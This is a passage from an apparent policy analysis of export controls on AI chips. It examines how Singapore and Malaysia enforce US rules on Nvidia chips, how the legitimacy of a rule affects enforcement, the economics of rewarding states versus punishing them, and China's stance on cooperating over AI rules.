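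These votes and memberships are better evidence of what developing countries want than China's speeches on their behalf. They show that many governments want more access to technology and a say in the rules, but not that those governments want China to have Nvidia's best chips or that any of them would refuse to be paid for restraint.

### Whether legitimacy changes what states do

Singapore gives the clearest evidence that the origin of a rule affects enforcement. Its law implements export controls that states have agreed on jointly, such as those of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Balakrishnan told parliament that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce controls that any of the world's 200 countries might issue on its own. After the Supermicro indictment, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs repeated this position in *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026) and added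 that American officials had not approached Singapore with information about anyone there.

Singapore's customs officers still assist American investigations as far as Singaporean law allows, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025). Prosecutors there charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to restricted Nvidia chips (WorldECR, 2025). They could act because they suspected deception. A dealer who openly sold the same chips to a Chinese company might have broken no Singaporean law, so some sales that Washington forbids could go unpunished in Singapore.

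Malaysia has gone further, even though it describes itself as neutral on unilateral sanctions (The Vibes' *Malaysia joins forces with US and Singapore on addressing trade*). In July 2025 it began to require permits for exports of American AI chips. Its trade ministry told companies to comply with international obligations "to avoid the risk of secondary sanctions", which are penalties for dealing with a sanctioned party (The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025). Applicants must show a re-export licence from the country the chips came from (Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*), so Malaysian officials now in effect check whether Washington has approved the sale.

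Malaysia seems to have required the permits because it feared losing access to American chips, whether or not it thought the American rule fair. A government that enforces a rule out of fear may enforce it only as much as it has to. In its notification to the WTO, Malaysia justified the permits by citing the security exception in trade law and UN Security Council resolutions rather than American law. Baker McKenzie was unsure whether Malaysia would look closely at chips bound for ordinary commercial AI in China, which have no obvious connection to weapons of mass destruction.

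Neither case isolates the effect of legitimacy. Both countries want American chips and trade heavily with China, and Balakrishnan openly cited Singapore's need for chips as a reason to watch the suppliers' rules. A fairer test would compare how the same country enforces two similar controls, one agreed internationally and one not. Singapore's laws nearly allow this comparison, but they show only which rules it has adopted, not how many chips it would have stopped.

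There is less evidence on inspections. Baldwin argues that punishments require more surveillance than rewards, because a state under threat gains by hiding what it does, while a state that expects a reward has a reason to prove that it complied. It may also fake the proof, so the payer still needs a way to check. Singapore's response to the diffusion rule fits this argument. Its trade ministry said it would support local companies that wanted to become approved operators, which would have received more chips in exchange for on-site reviews and regular reports to BIS. BIS dropped the rule before it became clear whether the companies would accept inspectors in practice.

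Denial could also make later agreements harder. Baldwin describes a "spill-over effect", in which punishing a state over one issue makes it less willing to cooperate on others, and a "scar effect", in which it remains less willing years later. In the price formula, a scar would add to the amount the state wanted before signing any agreement with the country that had punished it. If controls cut the price of restraint from $30 billion to zero but the scar added $15 billion, they would have replaced only half the payment.

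Nobody has measured such an amount for AI. Baldwin drew on psychology, deduction and intuition, and called the differences between rewards and punishments "tentative hypotheses". Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing access to AI could win support for the leader's preferred rules and even help the leader enforce export controls, but they don't test this either.

China's conduct gives some reason to doubt that the chip controls badly damaged its willingness to cooperate. In July 2026, almost four years after the first controls, it proposed a global system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models, according to Tao and Sun. The same paper says that every country may choose its own path in AI and that none should pursue a technological monopoly. China was therefore still willing to discuss common rules, but accepting common tests for AI models would be a much smaller concession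 than allowing inspectors into its data centres or promising to stay behind.
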